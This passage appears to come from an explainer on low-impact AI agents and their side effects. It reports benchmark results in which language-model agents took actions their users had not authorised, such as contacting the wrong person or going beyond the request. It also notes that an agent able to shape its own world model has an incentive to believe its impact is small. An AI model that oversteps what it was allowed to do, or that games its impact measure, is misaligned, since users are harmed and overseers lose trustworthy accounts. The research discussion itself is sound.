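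Naiff and Goel think measuring impact may still be somewhat simpler than specifying human values. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good will agree that it is a big change. A cautious agent could count an action as high-impact if anyone would, whereas there is no equally easy rule for combining people's values. Also, a penalty that overestimates impact only makes the agent less useful.

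They are more worried about the agent's model of the world, which earlier work had mostly not addressed. The agent uses this model to predict both the baseline and the consequences of its actions, so if the model is wrong, the penalty will be wrong too. What counts as low impact may also change as the agent learns more. Worse, an agent that can influence its own model has an incentive to make itself believe that its impact is small.

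### Side effects in language-model agents

Agents based on language models now send email, edit calendars and handle support requests, where side effects are rather different from physical damage such as a broken vase. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 such tasks. Each task contained a trap that could lead the agent to act without its user's authorisation, such as by changing the wrong item, going beyond the request or contacting the wrong person. The paper used fixed rules to check the record of each agent's actions for both task success and these violations.

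Violations occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% for the other kinds of trap. Among models that achieved their goals about equally often, violation rates differed by a factor of up to 4.7. How often an agent finishes its tasks is therefore a poor guide to how often it will do something it shouldn't.

The test judges actions by whether the user allowed them, not by how much they change. An email to the wrong client changes the world about as much as an email to the right one, by any measure that ignores who was supposed to receive it. Reversibility, which the gridworld penalties rely on, has similar limits. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a guard by Kang and colleagues that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. That could prevent an agent from deleting a database. But nobody can unsend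 an email, so a guard based only on reversibility would block the right message along with the wrong one.

Asking the user would resolve many of the ambiguous cases. The same work trained small models on examples of actions they must not take, then gave them new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. None of the trained versions learned to ask. The paper concludes that models have to learn to ask from examples of asking, so a penalty on wrong actions may not be enough.
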